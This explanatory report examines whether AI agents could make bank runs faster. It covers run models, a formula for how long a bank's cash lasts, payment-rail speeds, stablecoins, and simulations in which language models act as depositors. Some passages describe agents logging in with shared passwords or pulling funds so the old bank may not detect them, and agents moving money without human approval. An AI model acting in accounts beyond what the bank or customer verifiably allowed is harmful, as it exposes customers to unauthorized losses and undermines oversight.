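Depositors can withdraw at any time, but one who thinks about their bank only once a year is nearly as slow to leave as a lender with a one-year loan. An AI agent that checked on the bank every minute would remove this delay. If the model is roughly right, banks would then need more capital to be safe from runs.

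But there is a limit to this effect. If lenders can leave at any moment, He and Xiong prove, the threshold settles at the point where a forced sale would just cover the debts. In the example this is 1/0.6, or 1.67 times the debts, which is hardly more than the 1.64 for lenders who can leave once a week. Going from weekly to instant decisions would therefore make the run much faster, but it would start at almost the same point. (The exact numbers mean little, since He and Xiong chose them for illustration.)

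Being able to leave quickly can also make people more willing to stay, because they can change their minds later. In a model by He and Xiong, quick exits make runs less likely on balance only if the firm has reliable credit lines to replace the money that leaves. For a bank, the nearest equivalent is a central bank that is sure to lend. Whether quick exits make runs more likely may therefore depend on how much depositors trust the backstops.

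However, He and Xiong show in the published version of their paper that weak support, which keeps a firm alive only temporarily, can make runs worse if the value of the firm's assets is volatile enough. A likely reason is that lenders who have to stay may see the assets lose more value while others leave.

### What a central bank can learn during a run

*Liquidity standards and the value of an informed lender of last resort* (Santos and Suarez, 2019) models a central bank that does not know at first whether a bank is solvent. In the model, more time helps mainly because it lets the central bank find out.

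A shock hits a bank and may have damaged its loans. If it has, the bank is insolvent and closing it early limits the losses. If not, closing it would be a waste. Investors begin to withdraw before anyone knows whether the loans are damaged, and the bank pays them out of its cash. News about the loans arrives at a random time.

Good news ends the run, because investors then know that the central bank would lend if necessary. After bad news, the run continues until the bank runs out of cash and closes. If the cash runs out before there is any news, the central bank has to decide whether to lend based on the probability that the bank's loans are sound. With the numbers that Santos and Suarez use, it lends if that probability is greater than one in three. It will sometimes rescue an insolvent bank or let a solvent one fail.

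The chance that the central bank still doesn't know when the cash runs out is

(1 − *c*)^(*λ*/*r*)

where *c* is the bank's cash as a share of its debts, *λ* is the rate at which news arrives and *r* is the rate at which investors leave. In one of Santos and Suarez's examples, the bank holds 4.9% in cash, news takes 12 days on average, and investors get a chance to leave every six months on average. The cash then lasts nine days, and the central bank has a 53% chance of learning the truth in time.

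If the same investors could leave after one day on average, the cash would last 73 minutes. The central bank would have a 0.4% chance of learning the truth in time, so it would nearly always have to guess.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *λ* to *r*, so a faster run does not make the decision worse if the central bank learns faster by the same factor. Examining banks regularly before any trouble would also help, because a central bank that already knows the condition of the loans does not need to wait for news.

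Santos and Suarez designed the model for large investors' short-term loans to banks, and they expected insured deposits to be more stable. They wanted to explain why regulators should require banks to hold cash and other easily sold assets. Banks may not hold enough of these by choice. If a bank's owners expect the central bank to lend when in doubt, they gain from running out of cash early, before bad news can come out.

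*How Liquidity Standards Can Improve Lending of Last Resort Policies* (Santos and Suarez, 2014), a post on the New York Fed's blog, describes an earlier version in which the central bank uses the "breathing room" to find out whether the bank's failure would hurt the wider financial system. That may be even harder to learn in an hour than whether one bank's loans are good.

### A race between withdrawals and support

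Santos and Suarez's calculation of how long the cash lasts also works for a bank with ordinary deposits. Let *U* be the deposits at risk of leaving, *L* the money that the bank can raise to pay them, and *r* the rate at which they leave. The outflow is proportional to what is still there. At a rate of 1 per day, 63% of the deposits at risk leave on the first day and 63% of the rest on the second. After a time *t*, the bank has paid out

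*U*(1 − e^(−*rt*))

The money runs out when this equals *L*. Solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/*r*) ln(*U*/(*U* − *L*))

Suppose depositors may withdraw $60 million and the bank can raise $40 million. Then *U*/(*U* − *L*) is 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. At a rate of 1 per day, the money lasts about 26 hours, long enough for a central bank to hold meetings and value some collateral. At a rate of 1 per hour, it lasts 66 minutes. In either case, a backstop saves the bank only if it responds before the money runs out.

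If *L* is at least as large as *U*, the bank won't run out of money, however fast depositors withdraw. The made-up bank from the first section would be in this position if it had the average American share of uninsured deposits and only those were at risk. Depositors might then withdraw about $37 million, and the bank could pay out $42.3 million by using its cash and borrowing against its bonds.

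Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the race:

- Deposit insurance lowers *U*, because insured depositors have less reason to leave.
- Central bank lending raises *L*, because the bank can borrow against assets that it could not sell quickly at a good price.
- Withdrawal gates, which are rules that temporarily stop or cap withdrawals, lower *r*.
- Triggered facilities, which start when a stated condition is met and need no fresh decision by officials, shorten the response time. They leave *T* as it was until the support arrives.

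The table shows how much time the first three would buy the bank with $60 million at risk.

| Change | Time at 1 per day | Time at 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (*U* = 60, *L* = 40) | 26 hours | 66 minutes |
| More insurance (*U* = 50) | 39 hours | 97 minutes |
| More central bank lending (*L* = 50) | 43 hours | 108 minutes |
| A gate that halves the rate | 53 hours | 132 minutes |
| Enough insurance (*U* = 40) or lending (*L* = 60) to cover everything | No limit | No limit |

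Partial lending helps much less in a fast run. An extra $10 million lets a bank hold out nearly 17 hours longer in the slower run but only 42 minutes longer in the faster one, which may be too short to be useful. The last $10 million helps far more because it lets the bank hold out indefinitely. As runs speed up, it matters less how long a bank can hold out and more whether it can pay everyone who might leave.

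The formula also assumes that all of *L* is available from the start, but part of it may be a loan that the bank has yet to receive. If only $10 million of the $40 million is cash and the rest has to come from the central bank, the loan must arrive before the cash runs out, which takes about four and a half hours at a rate of 1 per day and 11 minutes at 1 per hour. If the run began in the morning, the Federal Reserve's usual evening payment would be too late in both cases.

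Rearranging the formula gives the amount of money a bank needs while it waits for the backstop. If the backstop takes a day and deposits leave at a rate of 1 per day, the bank needs enough to cover 63% of the deposits at risk, or $38 million. At a rate of 1 per hour, it needs practically all $60 million. If it had only $38 million in the faster run, it would need help within an hour.

### What the race leaves out

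The formula treats *r* as a fixed number, but at SVB it changed sharply from one day to the next. Assuming that only uninsured deposits left, the St. Louis Fed's figures imply a rate of about 0.3 per day on Thursday. Friday's expected withdrawals imply about 2.3 per day, more than seven times as fast, so a formula fitted to Thursday's outflow would have greatly underestimated Friday's expected rate.

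The rate also depends on what depositors expect of the backstops. If they are certain that the bank can pay everyone, they have little reason to start running, as in Diamond's example with a guarantee. If they think it will fall slightly short, each has a reason to avoid being last. The difference between nearly full and full coverage is therefore probably even greater than the formula suggests. Expectations could also defeat a gate, if depositors who expect one withdraw earlier to avoid it.

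In *Information Acquisition in Rumor‐Based Bank Runs*, He and Manela (2016) model the speed of a run as a result of what depositors learn. Depositors who hear a rumor about a solvent bank look for more information before deciding whether to withdraw, and those who learn little may wait a while before withdrawing. Research into the bank's cash can start a run even when the bank is solvent, because depositors may discover that it is short of cash. Public information about solvency can calm depositors and make them less eager to research the bank's cash. AI agents would make such research much easier. Whether that speeds up runs would depend partly on whether agents can more easily find information about a bank's cash or its solvency.

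Runs may also be faster when a bank's depositors have more connections to each other. Rajan and Ruaño found this with simulated depositors, while keeping the bank's finances the same. Their result is consistent with the evidence from SVB.

*U* can include insured deposits as well as uninsured ones, because in 2023 some large customers also emptied accounts that were probably insured. The made-up bank has about $58 million of insured deposits. If a tenth of this left too, the deposits at risk would rise from $37 million to about $43 million, slightly more than the bank could raise, and the bank would no longer be safe at every speed.

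Finally, more time does not make an insolvent bank solvent. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which appears to be the New York Fed research mentioned earlier, uses newspaper reports of 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs on the weakest tenth of banks ended in failure 59% of the time, while runs on the strongest tenth seldom did. Only 11% of the 53 runs that newspapers blamed on false rumors or confusion ended in failure, and those banks were weak or fraudulent.

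These findings are evidence against the most alarming implication of Diamond and Dybvig's model, that a panic can easily destroy a sound bank. But they come from a time before electronic banking, and Correia and colleagues found that strong banks often took steps to survive. Some got new capital from their owners or loans from other banks. Others stopped withdrawals for a time, often while examiners checked their books. A bank that lost its cash in 11 minutes would have little chance to do any of this unless it had arranged it beforehand.

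## Can AI agents already move deposits at machine speed?

As of late 2026, AI agents can read many people's bank balances and pay for their shopping, and at a few firms they have direct access to accounts that hold money. The largest American banks block the agents they detect. Payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks, can now complete a transfer in seconds, even on a Sunday. The main obstacle to agents moving deposits that fast is a lack of permission from banks and customers.

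### How agents get into accounts

The simplest method is screen control, in which a customer gives the agent a password and the agent logs in and clicks through the bank's website. The agent can then do nearly everything the customer can, unless the bank requires another check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Americans already share passwords with agents, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026). Two industry leaders warned at a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026).

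Open banking lets customers give an agent access to their account data without giving it a password. The customer allows the bank to share the data with an intermediary, which passes it to the agent. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, uses the intermediary Plaid to see balances, transactions and investments (Hong, *You don’t want rogue agents*, 2026). It can also buy things through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe (International Business Times, *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*, 2026). These abilities still fall well short of moving someone's savings to another bank.

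American open banking mostly shares account information, but British and European rules also let licensed firms start payments. In Britain, the largest banks must let these firms move money repeatedly between a customer's own accounts, within limits the customer sets once. An agent working through one of these firms would not need new approval for each transfer.

Some financial firms let agents connect directly. The American broker Robinhood has given agents access to customers' trading and payment accounts, according to The Asian Banker's *Central banks recalibrate while agentic AI moves into production*. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but Hong reports that customers had to approve each trade and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. A direct connection can give an agent less access than a shared password would,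 because the firm chooses what the agent may do.

For decades, companies have used treasury software that moves cash between accounts by fixed rules, for example to keep a set balance in the payroll account. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* warns that treasury systems or agents programmed to respond to risk alerts might move deposits without waiting for human judgment. A false alert could then trigger real withdrawals, whereas a person might have called the bank first. But companies usually require a second employee to approve large payments, so large withdrawals would still wait for a person unless the company automated or waived that approval.

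The consulting firm Curinos expects AI to affect deposits in three phases: first doing familiar tasks faster, then doing new ones such as watching interest rates continuously, and finally moving money for the customer. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* describes the industry as "still early" in this progression.

### Why the banks' blocks may not hold

In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them. Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley also restrict agents. The banks fear unauthorized transactions and financial losses, according to *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026).

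We can't infer much from these blocks about how a run would go, because the largest banks received much of the money that moved in 2023. An agent moving a customer's money from a troubled regional bank to JPMorgan would need access only at the regional bank, since receiving a transfer doesn't require anyone to log in.

An AI agent might be able to move a deposit without logging in to the bank that holds it. Many American savings apps can pull money from an account at another bank through the automated clearing house, once the customer has linked the two accounts. The old bank then receives an ordinary payment request and may never detect the agent. These transfers are slower than a wire and usually have limits, so they suit a household better than a company trying to withdraw its money within an hour.

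JPMorgan told Hong that it refuses agents that use customers' login details but supports data sharing through open-banking providers. Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which would let an agent identify itself and get the customer's permission. According to *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), digital identities of this kind may solve many of the problems with rogue agents.

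Banks may also offer their own agents. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Plans to Beat AI Disruptors at Their Own Game* (2026) reports that Fifth Third, an American regional bank, expects the industry to respond to AI cash-management tools by offering the same services. A bank's own agent would presumably be less likely to move money to a competitor.

Opening an account at another bank has been one of the slower steps in leaving a bank. Krogstrup and colleagues suggested in 2024 that identity rules might not prevent AI tools from opening an account for a customer who had uploaded documents and given the tool a mandate. Customers could then leave quickly even if they didn't already have a second account.

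### Barr's warning and the sceptics

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr described the official concern on November 16, 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. Charles (2026) quotes the main passages in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

According to Barr, major banks already find agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks cannot verify that such an agent is genuine, that the customer consented, or that its actions match the customer's instructions. Barr did not name the banks. He proposes guardrails that include strict authentication and technical limits on what agents can do.

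Barr also warned that AI agents could make bank runs "unfold in minutes", too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to intervene. Customers used to have to make transfers themselves, but agents could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move the money on their own. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) notes that legitimate agents pose this danger too. Better identity checks would therefore help against impostors but could make runs faster if banks responded by allowing more agents.

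The unverified agents are evidence that some customers, or criminals, are trying to use agents inside bank accounts. The warning also includes a forecast that many customers would let an agent move all their money on bad news, and the unverified agents are not evidence for it.

Other financial experts also worry about AI, though often for different reasons. In a Fed survey published three days before the speech, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their concerns included cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI and a possible fall in AI earnings, according to Reuters. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice president, pointed to similar market and cyber risks and to banks' reliance on a few technology suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

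Six weeks before Barr spoke, sceptics quoted in Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, said that technical hurdles and depositor inertia make it unlikely that Muse or another agent will soon move all consumers' deposits out of their banks.

They are probably right about that, but a run requires less. The hypothetical bank fails if about 40% of its deposits leave, whether or not customers at other banks move their money. The technical obstacles also look weaker at some banks than at others, and an agent needs access only to the bank in trouble.

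Inertia may be the stronger of the two objections. Millions of people leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing, although they could earn more with an hour's work. But a customer who uses an agent has to overcome inertia only once, to connect the accounts and give permission. After that, the agent carries on unless the customer stops it.

### A slow drain or a sudden run

The sceptics were writing days after Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, asked in late September whether an "agentic bank run" was coming. Slok argues that if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash, banks could lose many of the low-interest deposits that fund their loans. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5.0%, according to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his warning.

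A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year in interest, when it could earn $330 to $500 elsewhere. That gives it a clear reason to let an agent move the money. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Slok may be premature, but not by much.

However, this would not be a run by the definition used so far. People who move their money for a better rate don't care whether others are leaving, and waiting a month costs them only a month's extra interest. A bank can respond by raising its rate.

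That would hurt its profits. Suppose a fifth of the made-up bank's deposits, or $19 million, earns 0.1%. Paying 4% to keep this money would cost the bank about $740,000 more each year, or 15% of its equity. In *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, Beliūnas (2026) likewise expects agents to threaten bank profits long before they threaten deposits, and points out that most of the cash would stay in the banking system.

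A run on bad news is different because each depositor gains from withdrawing before the others. A higher interest rate does little to reassure someone who fears losing the principal, and it might even look desperate.

Still, the slow drain could make a later run more likely. It would weaken banks' profits and give customers a reason to connect an agent, open accounts elsewhere and approve automatic transfers. The agent could also use those permissions during a panic. Krogstrup and colleagues imagined tools that follow the customer's criteria, which might include both interest and the perceived safety of the bank. A customer may add the safety rule as an afterthought and forget about it until the agent follows it and empties the account.

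### How fast are the payment rails?

Even when the decision to withdraw is instant, the money has to move through a payment rail. Large-value rails still close at night or on weekends, but each region now also has an instant rail that never closes.

| Payment rail | Region | Hours | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | United States | 9 p.m. the evening before to 7 p.m. Eastern, Monday to Friday | Just under $10 billion |
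| FedNow | United States | Always open | $10 million since November 2025 |
| CHAPS | United Kingdom | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays | None |
| Faster Payments | United Kingdom | Always open | £1 million |
| T2 | Euro area | 2:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. Central European time on weekdays | None |
| SEPA instant transfers | Euro area | Always open | No common limit since October 2025 |

Banks can set lower limits for their own customers, and often do for households. They also accept large payments from customers for fewer hours than the payment systems are open.

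FedNow did not exist during the runs of March 2023. The average withdrawal from Signature on the day of its run was $11.6 million, which a treasurer could now send within a minute as two FedNow payments, each limited to $10 million. The $42 billion withdrawn from SVB would take 4,200 payments of the maximum size. RTP, a private American payment system, has the same limit, and both systems are always open.

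An AI agent can move deposits instantly only if the customer's bank sends instant payments. By late 2025, about 1,500 of the roughly 9,000 American banks and credit unions had joined FedNow, and many only received payments. If the bank doesn't send them, an agent trying to move a large sum on Friday night has to wait for Fedwire to open on Sunday evening, and probably for the bank's staff to arrive on Monday morning.

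Europe has gone further by requiring euro-area banks, since October 2025, to let customers send instant payments that arrive within ten seconds. The common limit on instant payments had been €100,000, the same as the deposit insurance limit. Now a customer can move a much larger uninsured balance, even on a Sunday, unless the customer or the bank has set a lower limit.

Banks check payments for fraud and sanctions before sending them. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Software does most of the checking but passes doubtful cases to staff. These checks could slow a run by agents, which would produce thousands of unusually large payments, some to accounts that the customer had never paid before. A bank could not count on that, because transfers between accounts that a customer uses regularly look normal.

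Large-value payment systems are due to open for longer. The Federal Reserve decided in 2025 to also run Fedwire on Sundays and weekday holidays, which it expects to begin in 2028 or 2029. The Bank of England has proposed opening CHAPS earlier on weekdays, from 2027 at the soonest. Longer hours would make ordinary business easier but leave authorities less of the weekend to deal with failing banks.

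Each payment a bank sends over Fedwire or FedNow comes out of its account at the Federal Reserve, so payments stop when the balance and any permitted overdraft run out. On the Thursday of SVB's run, Fedwire reopened at 9 p.m. Eastern, but the $100 billion that customers had lined up to withdraw stayed in the bank overnight because SVB was not sending it.

### Exits that never close

Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually at one dollar each, and people can trade them at any hour. Agents already use them. According to Charles, AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the crypto company Coinbase. That figure doesn't measure how much money moved, and x402 suits small payments for online services. Still, the transactions show that agents can pay at machine speed when no bank has to approve each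 payment.

A stablecoin used for such an exit can lose value under stress, as USDC did after the run on SVB. On the evening of Friday, March 10, 2023, its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion backing USDC was at SVB. With banks closed for the weekend, many holders could not exchange their tokens for dollars, so they sold them to each other. By Saturday the price had fallen to about 88 cents. It recovered after the government promised on Sunday to protect all of SVB's deposits.

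If Circle had lost every dollar it held at SVB, each token would still have been backed by about 92 cents. Some holders sold for less than that, apparently because they wanted to get out at once or feared that others would. They could sell on a Saturday because the tokens trade around the clock.

Stablecoins mainly give ordinary bank depositors another place to put their money, rather than a faster way to withdraw it. To buy them, depositors must first send dollars from a bank account through the same payment systems as everyone else. Tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded on a shared digital ledger, have a similar limit. Customers of the same bank can transfer them to each other at any hour without reducing the bank's total deposits, but moving the money to another bank requires that bank to accept it and the two banks to settle.

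Stablecoins are also a poor refuge for insured money. The FDIC announced plans to exclude them from pass-through insurance, according to Global Relay's *FDIC’s Hill*, and an interviewee told Banking Dive that their issuers can suffer runs. An agent looking for safety should therefore leave an insured balance in the bank, but one looking for the highest return might move it, especially if issuers or their partners find ways to pay rewards. International Business Times reports that an American regulator has left such rewards open to case-by-case review.

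Stablecoins could also make banks more fragile by concentrating their deposits. When households buy stablecoins, the issuer may put some of the money back into banks, where a few large, mostly uninsured deposits replace thousands of small, insured ones. The stablecoin issuer Circle had $3.3 billion at SVB, about 2% of the bank's deposits.

### Households or treasurers?

Households hold little of the money that leaves in a fast run, although Muse and other household products get most of the attention. It would take 1,160 households emptying accounts of $10,000 each to match one average withdrawal from Signature, and 4.2 million to match SVB's worst day. Few would have a good reason to withdraw, because their deposits are insured.

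At Signature, by contrast, a few dozen pieces of software could have started a fatal run if the largest depositors had automated their withdrawals.

The formula for how long a bank's money lasts can be used to estimate roughly how much automation Barr's "minutes" would require. For the bank that can raise $40 million against $60 million of deposits at risk to run out of money in half an hour, those deposits would have to leave at a rate of 2.2 per hour, enough to remove 89% of them within an hour. That is about 23 times the rate implied by the withdrawals SVB expected on its last day. Nearly all the important depositors would need software that could decide to withdraw and send the payment without human approval.

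A run driven by AI agents seems unlikely at most banks today because companies usually require a second approval for transfers. It is easier to imagine at a bank with very concentrated deposits, where withdrawals by a handful of firms would be enough to cause one. Corporate treasurers also have more to gain from automation than households do, since a company with $50 million at one bank has nearly all of it uninsured.

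Small and medium-sized firms could matter almost as much. Banks can currently expect these firms' money to stay for a few days after the biggest customers leave. If the firms adopted agents to monitor their banks, a bank might lose both groups' deposits on the same morning.

Insured households would matter most in Slok's slow drain. They could still join a run if their agents reacted to alarming news without checking whether the balance was insured, or had instructions to leave any bank in trouble.

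## How do AI agents behave in simulated runs?

Nobody has yet reported a bank run driven by AI agents, so the evidence on when agents with permission to move a customer's deposits would do so comes from simulations. In the most relevant ones, language models play depositors or investors who look after their own money, much as an agent would look after a customer's. Other simulations use language models as cheap substitutes for human depositors, to study how people behave.

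### Fifteen depositors and one bank

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes a simulation called FRAIL, in which fifteen copies of a language model hold deposits at the same bank. The game lasts twelve rounds, but the depositors don't know that. In each round they see the bank's cash, its long-term assets, its remaining deposits and the share withdrawn in the previous round, but they cannot talk to each other. Each depositor states a probability of withdrawing, and the computer uses that probability to decide at random whether it does.

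Deposits total 15 units. The bank holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 each if held to maturity but 0.85 if sold early. A depositor gets 1 per unit for withdrawing, or 1.114 for staying to the end if the bank survives.

The bank fails once withdrawals pass 8.48 units, or 57% of deposits. By then it has spent its cash and sold about 8.65 units of assets. The 6.42 units of assets it still has will pay 7.26, exactly what it owes the depositors who stayed, so any further sale at a loss makes it insolvent. If it fails at that point, those depositors get about 0.84 per unit.

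A depositor who stays therefore risks losing 0.16 to gain 0.114. Ignoring the option to withdraw later, staying is worth the risk only if the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models in five games each, with the same model playing every depositor in a game. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 games (77%). They also tested a version in which depositors could form a coalition whose members could not withdraw without notice, and a different game in which eight creditors decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower. The table shows how many of five games the bank or borrower survived.

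| Model | Bank | Bank, with coalitions | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 0 |

DeepSeek's model saved the bank every time but never saved the borrower, so it was not calm in general. Five games is also a small sample. By the paper's 95% interval, a model that lost all five might still save the bank in as many as 43% of games. DeepSeek's model also ran at a low reasoning effort, because at a higher setting it often ran out of space before answering. The low setting may explain some of the difference.

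Coalitions cut the failure rate to 26%, partly because they lock in deposits. The bank fails only if more than 8.48 units leave, so once a coalition has locked in 6.52 units, withdrawals by all the other depositors cannot make it fail. Coalitions had locked in an average of 6.35 units by the end of the first round. Depositors outside them also reported a steady probability of withdrawing of near 20%, whereas without coalitions it rose toward 53%. The bank still failed in nine of the ten games played by the two GPT models.

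### How much of the result comes from the set-up?

Fu and colleagues chose numbers with which the bank would survive if depositors cooperated and might fail if they didn't. The bank's assets and returns have the same proportions as those Rajan and Ruaño calculated for SVB, which was unusually fragile. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of what would happen at an ordinary bank.

But fragile finances only partly explain the agents' behavior. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the models, varying the quality of the bank's assets. The limits in the table follow from the parameters they used.

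| Version | Withdrawals the bank can survive | Games survived |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | 24% of deposits | 0 of 20 |
| Standard | 57% | 1 of 20 |
| Easier | 77% | 3 of 20 |

Even a bank that could lose three quarters of its deposits failed in 17 of 20 games.

The random draws may matter more. If every depositor states a 7% probability of withdrawing in every round, more than half will have left after twelve rounds, which is enough to break the standard bank. Yet an answer of 7% is presumably meant as a decision to stay. In one game, a Claude depositor gave 5% to express confidence. If all fifteen depositors did that in every round, the bank would still fail about one time in five.

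A few chance withdrawals can then set off a real run, because they appear in the next round's figures, next to a reminder in the prompt that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. The rise toward 53% shows that depositors reacted to what they saw, so chance alone cannot account for the failures. Letting the models simply choose whether to withdraw would separate the effect of chance from that of depositors' reactions, but Fu and colleagues leave this for later work.

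The simulated bank also has no deposit insurance and no central bank. A guarantee would remove the reason to withdraw, as in Diamond's example. If a central bank lent 80% of the face value of the long-term assets, the bank could pay out 88% of its deposits without selling anything. FRAIL therefore shows what might happen when both backstops are missing or arrive too late to help. The experiment doesn't test whether language models would trust a guarantee.

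Finally, the prompt asks the model to act as if it were "simulating the behavior of a single depositor". Some models may have imitated a nervous person, which isn't necessarily how they would act as a customer's agent.

### Trial and error in a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper of the European Central Bank, compare two types of AI investor in a simpler game. Fifty investors own one share each in a mutual fund, and thirty of them can choose between redeeming their share now and waiting. Redeeming pays 1. If *W* of the others redeem, waiting pays

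2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

where *θ* is a number between 0.4 and 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash, and the investors who wait bear that loss.

When *θ* is 0.6, waiting pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Waiting is better as long as fewer than 20 others redeem. Redeeming is better whatever the others do when *θ* is below 0.5, and waiting is when *θ* is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on what investors expect of each other, as in the Diamond–Dybvig model.

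The first type of investor uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each program keeps one score for redeeming and one for waiting, and usually picks the action with the higher score. It then moves the chosen action's score a tenth of the way toward what it earned. The programs often choose at random early in training to test both actions, but rarely do so later.

After 500,000 rounds, the programs had all learned to redeem when *θ* was below about 0.56 and to wait when it was higher.

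Anand and colleagues then made the investment risky, so that it paid 2 with probability *θ* and otherwise nothing. The average payment was unchanged, so in theory investors who care only about averages should behave as before. But the programs now redeemed at values of *θ* up to about 0.85. In the upper part of that range, waiting would have paid more on average even if everyone else had redeemed.

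For example, when *θ* is 0.8 and nobody redeems, waiting pays 1.6 on average, and the program's score for waiting stays near that level. Each default lowers the score by a tenth, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The program then switches to redeeming, although waiting is still better on average. Because it has nearly stopped experimenting, it doesn't try waiting often enough to correct the score. The chance of five defaults in any given five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but such streaks are bound to occur during long training.

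This is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Making the programs learn more slowly only delayed the effect. Reducing the losses helped more: when a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing, they stopped redeeming at a *θ* about 0.2 lower. Deposit insurance should therefore keep programs like these from learning to be overly cautious about bank failures, although Anand and colleagues did not test this.

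### Why the language models disagreed

The second type of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Anand and colleagues gave it the same description of the game thirty times, once for each investor. It had no past losses to learn from and treated a risky payment like a certain one with the same average, so the possibility of default had almost no effect on its choices. When one choice was better whatever the other investors did, all thirty made it.

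When the right choice depended on the others, they split. The model's written reasoning shows that this wasn't due to bad arithmetic. At a *θ* of 0.55, for instance, waiting stops being worthwhile once 13.3 others redeem, and in the version with default risk the investors' calculations averaged 13.6. But they made different assumptions about the others:

- Some expected everyone to see that waiting was best for the group, so they waited.
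- Some assumed that each of the others was equally likely to redeem or wait. That would mean 14 or 15 redemptions, slightly too many, so they redeemed.
- Some prepared for the worst case and redeemed.

All the agents received the same prompt, and the researchers set the model's randomness to zero. Even so, tiny numerical differences between queries were enough to change the model's reasoning.

In another version, each investor saw only a private estimate of *θ*, and the investors agreed more than when they all had the same information. They all expected the others to redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, and the group's behavior came close to the predictions of Goldstein and Pauzner's theory.

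In this experiment, AI agents with identical information disagreed when the choice was close, which makes it less obvious that agents will run together because they read the same news.

But disagreement would not necessarily save a bank. The made-up bank from the first section fails if about 40% of its deposits leave, so an even split among its depositors would destroy it. Depositors who had chosen to stay would also see others leaving and could change their minds. FRAIL gives them that chance in every round, while the fund's investors decide only once. This may be the main reason language models appear so much less prone to run on the fund than on the bank. The fund also always has enough assets to pay all thirty investors who might redeem, so it can never fail the way a bank can.

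In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik said that language models offer "more stability, but less predictability" than Q-learning. The language models are the better guide to consumer products such as Muse, because those products follow written instructions. But an agent that kept a record of its past losses might develop some of the Q-learning programs' caution.

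Anand and colleagues also found that fewer investors redeemed when the task never mentioned funds or money and called the two choices A and B. They suspect that financial language makes models more cautious because training on human feedback has made them averse to risk. If so, an agent told to "keep my savings safe" may withdraw money from a bank sooner than one given a more neutral instruction.

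### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models to predict what human depositors would do. These predictions may not show how an AI agent would act, because a good imitation of a person has to include fears and mistakes that an agent might not share. The predictions still matter as long as people make most of the decisions.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated three banks, based on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with fifty depositors each. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether each depositor would withdraw after reading the bank's figures, the latest withdrawals and posts by other depositors. The researchers used Twitter data from March 2023 to set how closely the depositors were connected.

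In the main simulation, SVB failed after 30% of its deposits left and First Republic after 40%, while the regional bank lost only 6%. The order is right, but it comes from a single simulation in which the researchers scripted part of SVB's decline. They also report that 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, which is hard to reconcile with SVB losing 30% of its deposits when 93% of its simulated depositors were uninsured.

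The more useful results come from varying the connections between the banks, with 20 simulations of each combination:

| Connections | First Republic fails |
|---|---|
| Bad news about SVB spills over, but depositors have no contacts | 1 of 20 |
| Depositors have contacts within their own bank | 1 of 20 |
| Some depositors have accounts at both banks | 4 of 20 |
| Accounts at both banks, and contacts | 13 of 20 |
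| Accounts at both banks, contacts and spillover | 17 of 20 |

When depositors share information and some have accounts at both banks, the danger can be much greater than either connection alone would suggest. A customer of both banks brings alarm from one to the other, and depositors who share information then spread it.

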